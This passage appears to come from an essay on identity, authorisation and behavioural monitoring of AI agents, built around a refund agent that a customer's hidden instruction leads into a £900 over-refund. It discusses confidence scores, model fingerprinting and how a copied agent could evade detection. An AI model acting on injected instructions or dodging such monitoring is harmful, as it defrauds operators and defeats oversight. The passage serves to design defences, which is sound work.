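The fourth premise is a forecast, and there is little good evidence for or against it. In one exercise, 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. Kodathala classified 11 case studies from it and attributed seven to failures of identity or authorisation. But the researchers were trying to manipulate the agents, so the exercise probably overstates the share of problems that outsiders cause. The sceptic's forecast may become more plausible as agents become more capable and work for longer without supervision.

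Even if the forecast is right, monitoring can be useful without detecting the misbehaviour itself, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Once someone notices that security updates have stopped, reliable identity records show which agent and instance disabled them and who operates it, whereas a shared API key would not single out the agent. The operator can then stop that agent, find others with the same configuration and check what else they changed.

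Excluding impostors also makes other controls more reliable. A spending limit on the refund agent does little to control spending if the agent can send requests as the billing agent. The sceptic is right that a company shouldn't treat a matching identity as evidence of good conduct, but the company still needs to require a match.

A record that attributes an action to an agent doesn't necessarily identify the person to blame. For the £900 refund, the record would lead to the retailer's agent, even though the customer wrote the hidden line.

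### Adding behaviour to identity

Some researchers would close the gap by making behaviour part of identity. Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuous relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. Their model has three layers. The declaration layer contains the agent's claimed name, the person or organisation it acts for and its authority. The observation layer records what it does, and the confidence layer estimates how well the two agree.

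Otsuka and colleagues don't give a formula for confidence, but it might work like this. Suppose the retailer starts out 99.9% confident that the refund agent is acting as declared. The agent then sends a refund to an unfamiliar card, which happens in 90% of thefts and 1% of honest refunds. The chance that something is wrong rises from 0.1% to

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

After a second such refund, it would rise to 89% if the two were independent.

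Unlike a certificate that is either valid or invalid, a gradual score would let the processor hold large refunds when confidence dropped to 92% and stop the agent at 11%. But a low score wouldn't show whether the cause was a stolen key, a hidden instruction, a substituted model or a poorly written policy, and each needs a different response. A thief who copied the agent could also keep the score high by issuing ordinary-looking refunds.

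This definition is hard to reconcile with Otsuka and colleagues' own doubt that behaviour can identify an agent, given how much its outputs vary. Miao and colleagues partly answer this doubt by identifying models from the pattern of variation. A model's random choice of one colour says almost nothing about which model it is, but 50 answers to each of five questions are usually enough to identify it.

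The same experiments show why this makes a poor fingerprint for an agent. The method identifies a model, which thousands of agents may share. It is also sensitive to harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues asked an unchanged DeepSeek model to reply in lower case or in a particular data format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. The retailer could make a similar change to its refund agent at any time. But a thief's exact copy, with the same model and instructions, should give the same pattern of answers as the original.

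Fixed rules avoid the need for a fingerprint. Otsuka and colleagues discuss Agent Behavioral Contracts, which attach a list of required and forbidden actions to an agent's identity when an authority issues it. The refund agent's contract might forbid any refund larger than the original payment, and software could block the £900 request if the shoes had cost £180. However, an agent can obey every rule in its contract while pursuing the wrong goal. The refund agent could give a full refund for every complaint without checking any of them, and still stay within the limit.

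The retailer would do better to record identity and behaviour side by side than to combine them into one score. An investigator could then see that the refund agent's refunds had doubled while its key and software were unchanged, and would know to look first at what the agent had been reading.
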